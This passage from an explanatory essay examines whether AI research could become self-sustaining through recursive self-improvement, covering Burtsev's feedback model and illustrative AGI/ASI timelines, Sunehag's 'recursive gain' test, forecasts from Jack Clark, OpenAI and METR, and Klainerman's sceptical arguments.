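Here *a* is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, *χ* (chi) is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, training and release, and *σ* (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Suppose an improvement could make research 6 per cent more productive, but half the benefit is lost and the next step is 2 per cent harder. Then *R* is 1.5, and the improvement's effect grows with each round. If three-quarters of the benefit is lost, *R* is 0.75 and the effect fades.

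In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more compute speeds up progress without changing *R*. A company can therefore make rapid progress while *R* is below 1, or *R* can pass 1 before anyone notices a difference. The length of each round also limits how fast improvements compound. If *R* is 1.5 and each round takes six months, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 every six months, however much the company spends.

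Companies can also pass the threshold together. Suppose that each improvement at either of two companies leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.5 at the other company, which reads about it or hires the people responsible. Neither company could sustain the process alone, but their combined *R* is 1.2.

Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback. He defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as the halfway point to the limit of current research methods, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) as 80 per cent of the way there.

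| Feedback | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| Weak, with *R* always below 1 | 21 | 53 |
| *R* briefly a little above 1 | 13 | 12 |
| Very strong | 4.5 | less than 1 |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody has measured *a*, *χ* or *σ*. In every case, *R* ends up below 1 because progress gets harder near the limit, though a new idea as important as the transformer could move the limit further away.

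In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) proposes testing whether the successor a system helps to build is better at the next round of improvement, either needing less work for a similar advance or getting further on the same resources. If it is, the system shows positive "recursive gain". Sunehag counts a series as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue from one system to the next. Chen and colleagues' swap test could check a single step, because it gives the old and new improvers the same budget.

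By this standard, progress can speed up without any recursive gain. Suppose one improvement takes 100 units of work and a company can do 10 units a month, so it finishes in ten months. The next improvement takes twice as much work, 200 units, but the company now has enough chips to do 50 a month, so it finishes in four months.

The test also depends on whether one counts only human work or the machines' work too. As AI systems take over research, each improvement may take less human effort but more computation. Progress would speed up if a shortage of people had been holding it back, but that wouldn't necessarily mean the systems were getting better at improving AI.

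### What forecasters expect

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that some AI system "could autonomously build its own successor" before 2029. Because he said "could", his forecast would be correct even if a company with such a system kept people in charge of the work. It would also be correct if the successor were no better at building the next system, so someone could accept his 60 per cent and still expect each later gain to be smaller than the last.

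OpenAI says it already has an automated research intern, and it aims to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. That date is a company's goal, not an estimate of how likely it is. Even a system that met the goal might carry out research projects by itself but be unable to run the whole process that produces a new model.

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study on a question closer to compounding. Forecasters estimated the chance that, by 2029, effective compute would be growing three times as fast as before. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the methods that use it. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). Both groups answered before most of the 2026 evidence on AI agents in research, so their views may have changed.

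Peter Bentley calls the idea of AI generating better and better AIs by itself "nonsense", and Klainerman (2026), a mathematician at Princeton, is also sceptical. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, he expects AI improvements that need new ideas or fundamental changes in design to remain human work for the foreseeable future. He accepts that systems such as AlphaEvolve have improved parts of the machinery behind AI, but argues that this is very different from a process that sustains its own improvement without people.

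He compares the problem to making a living cell from ordinary chemicals. After about 70 years, chemists can make many of a cell's components but still can't make them keep one another going. The comparison is a useful warning that success with separate parts doesn't guarantee success with the whole. But AI research already works as a whole, with people doing some of the steps. Companies can automate those steps one at a time and check that the process still works, which chemists trying to make the first cell can't do.

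Klainerman also asks what score a machine could have followed to discover calculus or general relativity. He argues that existing systems pursue objectives that people give them, whereas the great advances in science changed the framework itself. Nobody could have written down a score for general relativity in advance, but a training objective doesn't have to describe the discoveries that follow from it. Evolution, for example, selected for survival and reproduction, and it produced people who discovered calculus.

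His forecast would hold even if AI systems did all the coding and ran every experiment at a company, as long as people still supplied the major ideas. It would be wrong if an AI system came up with a change as fundamental as the transformer.
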